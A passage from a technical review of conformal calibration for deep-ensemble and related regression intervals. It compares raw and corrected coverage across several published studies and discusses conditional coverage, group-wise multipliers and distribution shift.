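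The ordinary calibration in the table rescales the uncertainty and adds a constant, choosing both to minimise the average gap between observed and nominal coverage across many levels. It more than doubled the ensemble's coverage but lowered the mean-variance network's from 82 to 68 percent, and all the methods ended up between 66 and 69 percent. Minimising the average can leave a large gap at 90 percent if that makes the gaps at other levels smaller. A constant chosen to match the 90 percent level would bring the ensemble's coverage above 66 percent, and that constant would be the conformal multiplier.

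### Ten regression datasets, with predicted noise

Dewolf and colleagues compared ensembles with and without correction on ten datasets, ranging from 135 to 52,397 examples. Each ensemble had five mean-variance networks, each with one small hidden layer. The uncorrected intervals used the mixture variance, so they included predicted noise. They averaged the results over 50 random splits of each dataset, with a fifth of the examples held out for testing.

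The raw and corrected ensembles are different networks. The raw ones were trained on all the remaining examples, while the corrected ones were trained on half of them, with the other half used for calibration. The widths below are in units of the target's standard deviation.

| Dataset | Raw coverage | Corrected coverage | Raw width | Corrected width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 92.8% | 89.3% | 1.19 | 1.32 |
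| Naval propulsion | 99.5% | 90.0% | 1.92 | 1.51 |
| Power plant output | 94.0% | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Robot arm | 94.8% | 90.2% | 1.03 | 1.62 |
| Residential buildings | 95.9% | 90.9% | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Crime rates | 94.0% | 90.8% | 1.85 | 1.65 |
| Facebook comments | 96.0% | 90.1% | out of range | out of range |
| Blog comments | 95.9% | 90.0% | out of range | out of range |
| City traffic | 88.4% | 89.8% | 2.23 | 2.57 |
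| Student test scores | 90.1% | 90.2% | 2.96 | 3.03 |

The raw ensembles covered 94 percent of the true values on average, perhaps partly because averaging calibrated members makes an ensemble underconfident, as it did in Yang and Yee's study. They reached the nominal level on nine datasets and missed it only on the traffic data, by 1.6 points. That shortfall is weak evidence of overconfidence, because each traffic test set had 27 examples and coverage varied by about 10 points from split to split.

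Coverage for other uncorrected methods in the comparison was clearly too low in some cases and too high in others. Quantile regression covered 81 percent of the traffic values and 84 percent of the test scores, but 99.7 percent of the naval values.

Halving the training set hardly changed the accuracy on the power plant and crime data, so the changes there are due almost entirely to the correction, which made the intervals 11 percent narrower on both. Lowering a Gaussian interval's coverage by the same amounts would require narrowing it by 13 and 10 percent, respectively.

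On the naval data, the raw deep ensemble explained only 81 percent of the variance in the target, while the other neural networks explained about 99 percent. After correction, the ensemble's intervals were 1.51 wide, compared with 0.20 for a random forest. Both had 90 percent coverage after correction, so anyone who looked at coverage alone would miss how much worse the ensemble was.

Correct coverage is not always informative either. The test-score ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated without correction, but its intervals were 2.96 wide, compared with 3.24 for an interval that ignores all the inputs and spans the middle 90 percent of the scores.

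### Two datasets with exploding widths

Most Facebook and blog posts get few comments and a handful get a great many, so the datasets of comment counts are extremely skewed. On these datasets, the ensembles' average interval widths were about a hundred times those of other methods. Dewolf and colleagues considered these widths nonsensical and left them out of the results.

Raw coverage was 96 percent on both datasets, which looks like a mild excess when coverage is considered alone. Correction lowered it to 90 percent, but the average widths remained out of range. Corrected random forests had the same coverage with widths of 0.38 and 0.49.

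The cause is the predicted noise. A Gaussian loss penalizes the square of the error, so training on a few enormous targets strongly pushes a network toward predicting enormous variances. When Dewolf and colleagues discarded the targets above a threshold, the interval widths fell sharply. Taking the logarithm of the targets improved the models' predictions but not their intervals.

They also suggest a more favourable reading, that a model has almost no information about the outcome for an extreme post, and a very wide interval may reflect that uncertainty better than a mild extrapolation from ordinary posts. That would justify huge intervals at a few inputs, but it wouldn't make the average width any more useful.

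### Removing the noise estimate

Dropping the predicted noise and keeping only the spread among the ensemble members' predictions brought the interval widths on the skewed datasets back to normal. But the ensembles then no longer came close to the required coverage, and Dewolf and colleagues compare this behavior to that of ordinary dropout networks.

Their results for dropout show how much coverage can depend on the noise term. They tested one version that used only the spread of 50 runs and another that also predicted a variance. Neither is a deep ensemble, and the spread depends on the dropout rate, which they tuned for each version. The effect may therefore be larger or smaller for separately trained networks. The last column divides the average corrected width of the spread-only version by its raw width.

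| Dataset | Raw coverage, spread alone | Raw coverage, spread plus noise | Change in width, spread alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 58.0% | 94.2% | × 2.6 |
| Naval propulsion | 96.2% | 100.0% | × 0.95 |
| Power plant output | 35.2% | 93.9% | × 3.7 |
| Robot arm | 67.1% | 95.1% | × 2.2 |
| Residential buildings | 87.2% | 97.4% | × 1.8 |
| Crime rates | 54.6% | 92.5% | × 2.7 |
| Facebook comments | 80.2% | 96.9% | × 1.3 |
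| Blog comments | 61.2% | 96.5% | × 1.6 |
| City traffic | 46.7% | 86.5% | × 2.9 |
| Student test scores | 30.9% | 88.4% | × 4.2 |

Without the noise term, average coverage was 62 percent instead of 94. The naval data, which contain little noise, were the exception, as in the 2017 experiments.

The spread-only intervals were too narrow even when the networks were accurate. The dropout networks explained about 95 percent of the variance in power plant output, yet their intervals contained only 35 percent of the true values. With thousands of examples and just four input variables, the runs agreed closely, and the remaining error was small but much larger than their disagreement.

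After correction, coverage on all ten datasets was between 89.7 and 91.3 percent.

### The cost of holding out calibration data

On three of the ten datasets (concrete, robot arm and residential buildings), the raw deep ensembles had both higher coverage and narrower intervals than the corrected ones. The raw ensembles had twice as much training data and made better predictions. Rescaling alone could not have caused both differences, because narrowing an interval around a fixed prediction never raises its coverage.

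The loss was largest on the robot arm data. The ensemble explained 93 percent of the variance when trained on all the training data and 70 percent when trained on half of it, and the corrected intervals were 58 percent wider than the raw ones. Part of this loss was specific to these ensembles. A single ordinary network trained on half the data explained 88 percent of the variance. Its corrected intervals, which had the same width everywhere, had an average width of 1.14, compared with 1.62 for the ensemble.

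When a model's coverage is already close to the nominal level, the correction can improve it only slightly, and the loss of training data can outweigh the benefit. On the student test scores, the raw and corrected ensembles' coverage differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points, and the raw intervals were 2 percent narrower. Dewolf and colleagues found the same tendency in other methods. For example, Gaussian processes on the residential data had 92.8 percent coverage with a width of 0.54 before correction, and 89.9 percent coverage with a width of 0.68 afterwards.

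Splitting the data evenly between training and calibration makes the corrected intervals wider than necessary. When Dewolf and colleagues instead used three quarters of the data for training and one quarter for calibration, the intervals became 7 percent narrower on average, and coverage didn't change significantly.

With larger datasets, an even smaller share of the data can be used for calibration. For the robot arm, half the available data is about 3,280 examples, which keeps the coverage from one calibration set within about half a point of its average. Calibrating on 1,000 examples would double that variation to about one point but leave 70 percent more data for training. The traffic dataset is too small for this, because half of it is only 54 examples, and coverage then varies by about 4 points from one calibration set to another.

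Dewolf and colleagues also tried to avoid setting aside calibration data by training on all the data and calibrating on the same examples. Coverage dropped sharply for some models, as expected when the networks have been trained on the calibration examples.

Zerva and Martins applied the correction to networks they had already trained, so the raw and corrected intervals have the same centres, and comparing them isolates the effect of rescaling. The calibration labels came from the 2020 data, which the networks had not used. A user with those labels could have fine-tuned the networks on them instead.

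### Ensembles that predict whole curves

Matlia and colleagues measured coverage after conformal correction for ensembles of DeepONets, networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations. A DeepONet takes a function, such as the initial state of a wave, and predicts the solution at any requested point. Their version has layers designed for quantum computers, but the main experiments used exact classical equivalents. The ensemble members differed only in their random seeds and data order, and the error bar was based only on the spread of their predictions.

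Their measure, query-averaged coverage, is the fraction of requested points covered on each new function, averaged over the test functions. A result of 90 percent could mean that every curve leaves its band at a tenth of the points, so that none lies entirely inside, or that nine curves in ten stay inside and the tenth lies wholly outside. Covering every point of a curve is a stronger requirement and generally needs wider bands.

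At a 90 percent target, corrected coverage ranged from 88.4 to 92.1 percent over two synthetic problems and three tasks with power-grid data. The lowest figure came from four networks that computed the integral of a function. With 50 calibration functions and 30 points on each, the guaranteed average for this task is 88.2 percent. Eight networks that predicted a travelling wave covered 89.0 percent, slightly below their guaranteed average of 89.6 percent. The theorem concerns the average over many calibration and test sets, so this shortfall doesn't contradict it.

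The main results include neither the raw coverage nor the multiplier, so they can't show whether the DeepONets' disagreement was calibrated.

They do contain some evidence about ensemble size. On the wave problem, going from four to eight members reduced the average corrected width by 15 percent, from 0.062 to 0.053, while the prediction error fell by only 4 percent. If the errors are Gaussian and proportional to the true spread, eight members should narrow corrected intervals by about 16 percent even without better predictions, because they estimate the spread more steadily. On the integration task, the average width instead rose from 0.004 to 0.005, but coverage also rose, from 88.4 to 92.1 percent.

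*Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (Chin, 2026), another study of networks that predict physical fields, obtained 89.1 percent coverage after correction at the same target. It used five networks trained on 800 examples of steady heat conduction.

### Further measurements from 2025 and 2026

Raw intervals can also be too narrow when the ensemble comes from a model trained to produce a whole distribution. *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) tested two such models, one trained on the CRPS, on four simulated systems. Most raw ensembles covered too few values. Correction brought coverage to between 90 and 92 percent on three systems, but coverage was too high throughout the fourth.

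The corrected intervals were wider than the raw ones but kept their spatial pattern. On the first three systems, they also improved a score that adds an interval's width to a penalty for missing the true value, except for one model on one system, where the score stayed the same. The reduction in the penalty therefore usually outweighed the extra width.

*Optimization-based Online Conformal Prediction for Multi-step Forecasting* (2025) reports that, before correction, Gaussian regions fitted to forecast samples covered 69.8 percent of outcomes on one dataset and 61.1 percent on another, at a 90 percent target. Online conformal methods, which keep adjusting as outcomes arrive, reduced a calibration error computed over eleven levels from 0.190 to between 0.081 and 0.143 on the first dataset, and from 0.210 to between 0.065 and 0.099 on the second. The samples don't necessarily come from separately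 trained networks, so these figures are only indirect evidence about deep ensembles.

A noise estimate doesn't guarantee good raw coverage either. Jordahn and colleagues compared single mean-variance networks with two conformal methods on 13 prediction targets, including molecular properties and people's ages. Most of the mean-variance networks missed the expected coverage, while the conformal methods reached it. Dewolf and colleagues got their good raw coverage with small networks, which are less able to memorise their labels.

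Corrected intervals can still fall short of their target coverage on time series, where successive examples are not exchangeable. Schweizer, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction*, tested several kinds of predictor, including deep ensembles of 15 networks, on six collections of time series, updating the calibration set after each new observation. Scores that divide the error by the spread adapted strongly to each input but could leave substantial undercoverage when the spread was a noisy indicator of the error. Scores that add a margin to an existing interval were generally more robust.

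The table lists the main measurements. The change in width is the corrected width divided by the raw width, and a blank means the study's main results do not include the figure. For Dewolf and colleagues, the change in width also reflects the smaller training set.

| Study | Raw interval | Target | Raw coverage | Corrected coverage | Change in width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zerva and Martins, five networks | Spread alone | 90% | 29.1% | 91.3% | × 7.1 |
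| Dewolf and colleagues, dropout | Spread alone | 90% | 30.9–96.2% | 89.7–91.3% | × 0.95 to × 4.2 |
| Dewolf and colleagues, five networks | Spread plus predicted noise | 90% | 88.4–99.5% | 89.3–90.9% | × 0.78 to × 1.58 on eight datasets |
| Matlia and colleagues, four or eight networks | Spread alone | 90% | | 88.4–92.1% | |
| *Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* | Ensemble from a probabilistic model | 90% | Mostly below 90% | 90–92% on three of four systems | Wider |

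## What the correction leaves unrepaired

The conformal multiplier keeps the spreads in the same order, so an input on which five networks agree closely on a wrong answer still gets one of the narrowest intervals. Suppose the spread at such an input is 0.05 and all five networks are wrong by about 1. A multiplier of 4.1, as in the earlier example, gives an interval of ± 0.2, which misses the true value by about 0.8. The conformal guarantee allows this because it limits only how many true values fall outside their intervals.

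Chance alone can make the misses cluster where the networks agree. Suppose an ensemble of five networks has Gaussian errors, and its true spread and typical error are the same at every input. A multiplier that gives exactly 90 percent coverage overall then gives only about 60 percent coverage among the tenth of inputs with the smallest computed spreads. A user who acts only on the predictions with the narrowest intervals would get far less than 90 percent coverage.

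The spread can also understate the error for some kinds of input. Suppose half the inputs are easy and half are hard, and the spread is 1 for all of them. The errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 for easy inputs and 1.73 for hard ones.

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width, one multiplier | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Coverage, one multiplier | 98% | 82% | 90% |
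| Half-width, separate multipliers | 1.64 | 2.85 | 2.25 |
| Coverage, separate multipliers | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With one multiplier, the overall coverage is exactly right, but intervals for hard inputs miss the true value nine times as often as intervals for easy ones. Using a separate multiplier for each group corrects the coverage of both and makes the intervals slightly narrower on average, but the user has to know which group each input belongs to.

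### Why no method can promise coverage at every input

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose intervals for a drug's effect have 95 percent marginal coverage but are wrong for every patient under 25.

Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage at every individual input whatever the data distribution. When inputs vary continuously, a method with such a guarantee must produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. Suppose a method is given a thousand examples and must produce an interval at a new input. Outcomes might jump to a very different value in a tiny region around that input that contains none of the examples. The guarantee has to hold in that case too, so the interval must usually include the distant value, however distant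 it is.

Barber and colleagues then ask for less. They require the nominal coverage only within groups that make up at least a fraction δ of all inputs, but they require it for every such group. There is a simple way to achieve this. If the intervals miss at most a fraction αδ of all true values, then even if all the misses fall in one group of size δ, that group's miss rate is at most

$$\frac{\alpha\delta}{\delta}=\alpha.$$

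Using 99 percent intervals everywhere is therefore enough to guarantee 90 percent coverage in every group that contains at least a tenth of the inputs. With Gaussian errors, these intervals are 57 percent wider than 90 percent intervals, and the difference is larger with heavier tails. Barber and colleagues' main theorem is that no method can do essentially better in expected length.

The result depends on protecting every possible group, including groups of patients who have nothing in common. A modified form of split conformal prediction can protect a limited collection of groups that the user names in advance, such as patients similar to a given one. How much wider the intervals become depends on how complex the collection is. Some methods can also approach conditional coverage as the data grow, if the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with the input. *Conditional predictive inference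 with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes further compromises, including a method by Zhang and Candès that assumes the conformal scores follow a mixture of distributions.

If the ensemble's spread were proportional to the typical error at every input, and the error distribution had the same shape everywhere, multiplying the spread by one constant would give correct conditional coverage. The impossibility result doesn't rule this out, but it means the user can't know from the calibration set alone whether these conditions hold.

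### A separate multiplier for each group

Mondrian conformal prediction, the standard correction for known groups, sorts the calibration examples into groups and computes a separate multiplier from each group's scores. The earlier coverage proof then applies within each group, because examples from the same group are still exchangeable. The user must define the groups before looking at the calibration scores, because the proof does not hold for groups chosen to fit those scores.

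Smaller groups make each multiplier less certain. With 300 calibration examples and a 95 percent target, coverage varies by about 1.3 percentage points from one calibration set to another. With 100 examples in each of three groups, coverage within a group varies by about 2.1 points. At the same target, a group with fewer than 19 examples gets an infinite interval.

*Conformal Calibration for Multi-Modal Regression with Missing Modalities* (Azizi, 2026) used groups based on disagreement. It studied models that combine several sources of information, such as the text, photographs and tabulated features of Swiss apartment listings. Azizi trained a separate model to predict the target from each source alone, and used the standard deviation of the models' predictions as the disagreement score. This score may not behave like the spread of a deep ensemble, because each model sees different information.

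Azizi compared three corrections at a 95 percent target. The first added the same amount to both ends of every interval. The second added more when disagreement was higher. The third correction divided the inputs into thirds by disagreement and calibrated each group separately. The averages below are for the third of inputs with the highest disagreement, over four datasets, three prediction models and five random seeds.

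| Correction | Coverage where disagreement is high |
|---|---|
| Same amount everywhere | 92.3% |
| Amount grows with disagreement | 93.7% |
| Separate correction for each third | 94.8% |

Scaling by disagreement removed about half of the coverage shortfall, and using separate groups removed nearly all of it. With scaling, coverage in the other two thirds was still slightly above 95 percent, so the intervals there were slightly too wide and those for the difficult cases were too narrow. Using separate groups gave the difficult cases wider intervals.

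Scaling also narrowed the intervals only slightly overall. The average interval became 3.5 percent narrower on the apartment data and 1.7 percent narrower on Pawpularity, and barely changed on the other two datasets. Of the 60 runs, 39 had narrower intervals, 8 had wider intervals and 13 had intervals of exactly the same width. In those 13 runs, tuning probably set the weight on disagreement to zero.

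### Tests of disagreement as a scale

Few studies of ordinary deep ensembles isolate how much scaling by the spread narrows the intervals or evens out coverage between groups.

In *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023) trained five-member ensembles to predict numbers from images. They initially set each interval's width from the spread of the members' predictions alone, with no noise estimate, and then applied a conformal correction that added the same amount at each end. They also calibrated constant-width intervals around a single network's predictions. The table compares the two methods on validation images from the same source as the training data.

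| Target | Reduction in average error | Reduction in interval width |
|---|---|---|
| Regional wealth | 8% | 8% |
| Heart ventricle volume | 9% | 12% |
| Brain tumour area | 1% | 4% |
| Skin lesion area | 8% | 28% |
| Cell nuclei area | 10% | 14% |
| Building area | 15% | 23% |

More accurate predictions would narrow the intervals even if the spread contained no information. On regional wealth, accuracy seems to explain all of the narrowing. On skin lesions, it explains only a small part, so the spread probably distinguished easy images from hard ones. This comparison is rough because average error and the width needed for 90 percent coverage don't have to change by the same proportion.

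*Uncertainty quantification via conformal prediction in data assimilation* reports a similar advantage for an ensemble of convolutional networks. Intervals scaled by the networks' standard deviation kept about 90 percent coverage and were smaller than constant-width ones. A random forest estimated the scale, so it was not quite the raw spread.

*Data-Driven Modeling of Molten Chloride Corrosion Using Static Test Data* defines both kinds of interval for its four tree-based models, but its discussion gives no separate results for the two. Its corrected intervals were well calibrated over 600 random splits of the 291 experiments. Conformal prediction can calibrate intervals built with almost any scale, so this result is not evidence that the models' disagreement helped.

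Scaling intervals by disagreement can also overcorrect. In *Efficient Normalized Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Quantification for Anti-Cancer Drug Sensitivity Prediction*, Nolte, Ghosh and Pal (2024) predicted how strongly 24 drugs affect 504 cancer cell lines. They tested constant-width intervals and intervals scaled by the spread of dropout predictions from the same network. They also tested a network that ends in 15 decision trees and derives its error bars mainly from the variances stored in the trees' leaves. The table gives coverage at a 90 percent target for three ranges of the true response.

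| True response | Constant width | Scaled by dropout spread | Scaled by tree variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 | 95.0% | 89.8% | 94.0% |
| 2 to 4 | 75.3% | 92.5% | 87.3% |
| Above 4 | 72.3% | 97.9% | 84.7% |

Constant-width intervals were much too narrow for strong responses. Intervals based on the dropout spread overcorrected this and were 46 percent wider on average than those based on tree variance. Adding the disagreement between the 15 trees to their variance raised coverage of the strongest responses only from 84.7 to 85.3 percent and increased the average width by less than 1 percent.

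These groups depend on the true response, which a user doesn't know in advance. Even perfect intervals would cover the highest values less often, because these include cases where noise pushed the outcome unusually high. The test is therefore stricter than conditional coverage for a given input.

The clearest support for multiplying disagreement comes from bootstrapping. In *PCS-UQ*, Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained the most accurate of eight model types on 1,000 random resamples of the data, then compared multiplying the range of predictions with adding a constant to it. Both corrections aimed at 90 percent coverage on Miami house prices, but only multiplication reached it for houses larger than 2,850 square feet. They found similar differences on other datasets. However, the range of predictions in this study includes variation from the training sample and the choice of model,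 which the spread of an ordinary deep ensemble leaves out.

Intervals can be scaled by a second model's prediction of the error size instead of by disagreement, but the results vary. In *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026), a study of models that rank stocks, this scaling reduced the coverage gap between the most and least uncertain thirds of predictions by a factor of 4.9, from about 22 percentage points to 4. In Azizi's tests, a learned scale produced wider intervals than the unscaled correction did in 47 of 60 runs.

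Nolte and colleagues also tried a learned scale, and its 90 percent intervals covered only 70 percent of all test values. They attribute this to a random forest that failed to predict the errors on new data. But a poor scale can't by itself lower marginal coverage. More likely, the forest had been trained on the calibration examples, which would have made the multiplier too small.

### When the data change after calibration

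Gustafsson and colleagues designed their benchmark to test what happens when new images differ from the calibration images. They calibrated every method to exactly 90 percent coverage on validation data and then measured coverage on a separate test set. The table shows three of the ten methods.

| Target and change in the data | Ensemble, spread alone | Single network, constant width | Mean-variance ensemble |
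|---|---|---|---|
| Cell count, no change | 89.9% | 91.2% | 90.1% |
| Cell count, trained on 50–150, tested on 1–200 | 50.1% | 55.4% | 58.7% |
| Cell count, 50–150 missing from training | 67.7% | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| Chair angle, no change | 91.0% | 90.5% | 91.0% |
| Chair angle, trained on 15–75°, tested on 0–90° | 61.2% | 61.6% | 61.7% |
| Chair angle, 30–60° missing from training | 75.0% | 66.0% | 73.1% |
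| Regional wealth, different African countries | 87.3% | 87.1% | 86.6% |
| Heart ventricle volume, relaxed instead of contracted | 70.7% | 60.3% | 79.6% |
| Brain tumour area, different scans | 87.8% | 88.6% | 86.8% |
| Skin lesion area, Australia instead of Austria | 74.2% | 70.8% | 82.3% |
| Cell nuclei area, different hospitals | 81.3% | 84.1% | 54.9% |
| Building area, rural Austria instead of US cities | 77.2% | 63.8% | 81.2% |

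All ten methods, including those with a conformal guarantee, became highly overconfident on many of the datasets. The guarantee requires the test images to be exchangeable with the calibration images, and they were not, so this result doesn't contradict the theory. Gustafsson and colleagues warn that the guarantee can give users a false sense of security.

The ensemble's spread gave some protection. On the six real-world datasets, its intervals contained the true value 80 percent of the time on average, compared with 76 percent for the constant-width intervals. Part of this advantage may come from the ensemble's better predictions. Adding predicted noise improved coverage on the heart, skin and building datasets but made it much worse on cell nuclei, lowering the average to 79 percent.

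On the synthetic datasets, the ensemble's spread seems to help more when the networks have to bridge a gap in the training range than when they have to extrapolate beyond its ends. About two thirds of the chair images lay within the range of angles used for training. If coverage stayed at 90 percent for those images, the ensemble covered about 45 percent of the chairs in the missing middle range, but only about 4 percent of those beyond the ends. The same calculation for cell counts gives about 45 percent in the middle and 10 percent beyond the ends. Kahle and Zipoli's networks for pairs of atoms also moved away from the true curve together outside their training range.

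A system could refuse to predict when its inputs look unfamiliar. Gustafsson and colleagues tested this by rejecting images on which the ensemble disagreed more than it did on 95 percent of the validation set. For the heart images, the mean-variance ensemble rejected 31 percent, and coverage of the remaining images fell from 79.6 to 76.3 percent. For the buildings, it rejected 43 percent, and coverage rose only from 81.2 to 83.8 percent. The rejected images were not consistently the ones whose intervals missed the true value.

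Another rule rejected images whose internal features were unlike those in the training data. On cell counts beyond the training range, it raised the coverage of a single mean-variance network from 54 to 89 percent by rejecting 46 percent of the images. On the heart data, it rejected 29 percent and raised coverage only from 73 to 75 percent. Gustafsson and colleagues could not explain why the rule worked so much better on synthetic images.

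### Conformal methods that adapt to a shift

If users can reproduce the change on the calibration examples, they can calibrate again. Azizi tested this for models that lose one of their sources of information. On IMDB-WIKI, a dataset of face photographs, coverage fell from the intended 95 percent to 75.8 percent when the model received only tabular data. Azizi then removed the same information from the calibration examples and recalculated the correction. Coverage returned to 95.3 percent, but the intervals became 125 percent wider. The predictions had become much less accurate, and recalibration widened the intervals to reflect this without improving the predictions.

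A correction based on a mixture of missing-data cases worked less well. Its intervals had 93.3 percent coverage when only tabular data remained and 99.8 percent when only the text was missing. In the second case, they were about twice as wide as necessary. Using a single multiplier for easy and hard groups causes the same problem.

Sometimes the mix of inputs changes, but the relationship between inputs and outcomes does not. For this case, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues proposed weighted conformal prediction in 2019. It gives each calibration score a weight proportional to

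$$w(x)=\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{calibration}}(x)},$$

the ratio of how common the input is in the new data to how common it was in the calibration data. The multiplier is then a quantile of the weighted scores, with an additional weight for the new input.

In the example of easy and hard inputs, suppose hard ones make up 90 percent of the new data instead of half. The old multiplier of 2.33 would cover only 84 percent. Weighting each hard example nine times as heavily as an easy one raises the multiplier to 2.77 and restores 90 percent coverage overall. Coverage still differs between the groups, at 99 percent for easy inputs and 89 percent for hard ones.

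The method requires the ratio $w(x)$, which users usually have to estimate, and calibration examples of every kind that occurs in the new data. The cell-count networks that had to extrapolate had no calibration images with more than 150 cells, so no choice of weights could have shown how large their errors would be. In 2023, the same researchers analysed fixed weights, such as weights that favour recent examples. They proved a limit on the loss of coverage, but calculating that limit requires knowing how much the data have changed.

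Online methods adjust the intervals as new outcomes arrive, so they don't need to estimate the change. For a 90 percent target, a typical rule widens the intervals after a miss by nine times as much as it narrows them after a success, so the width is stable only if one outcome in ten is a miss. The rule controls average coverage over a long period, even if the data keep changing, but coverage can be poor just after a sudden shift. The rule also requires the true values soon after each prediction, which rules out many uses of an ensemble, such as screening molecules that nobody will measure.
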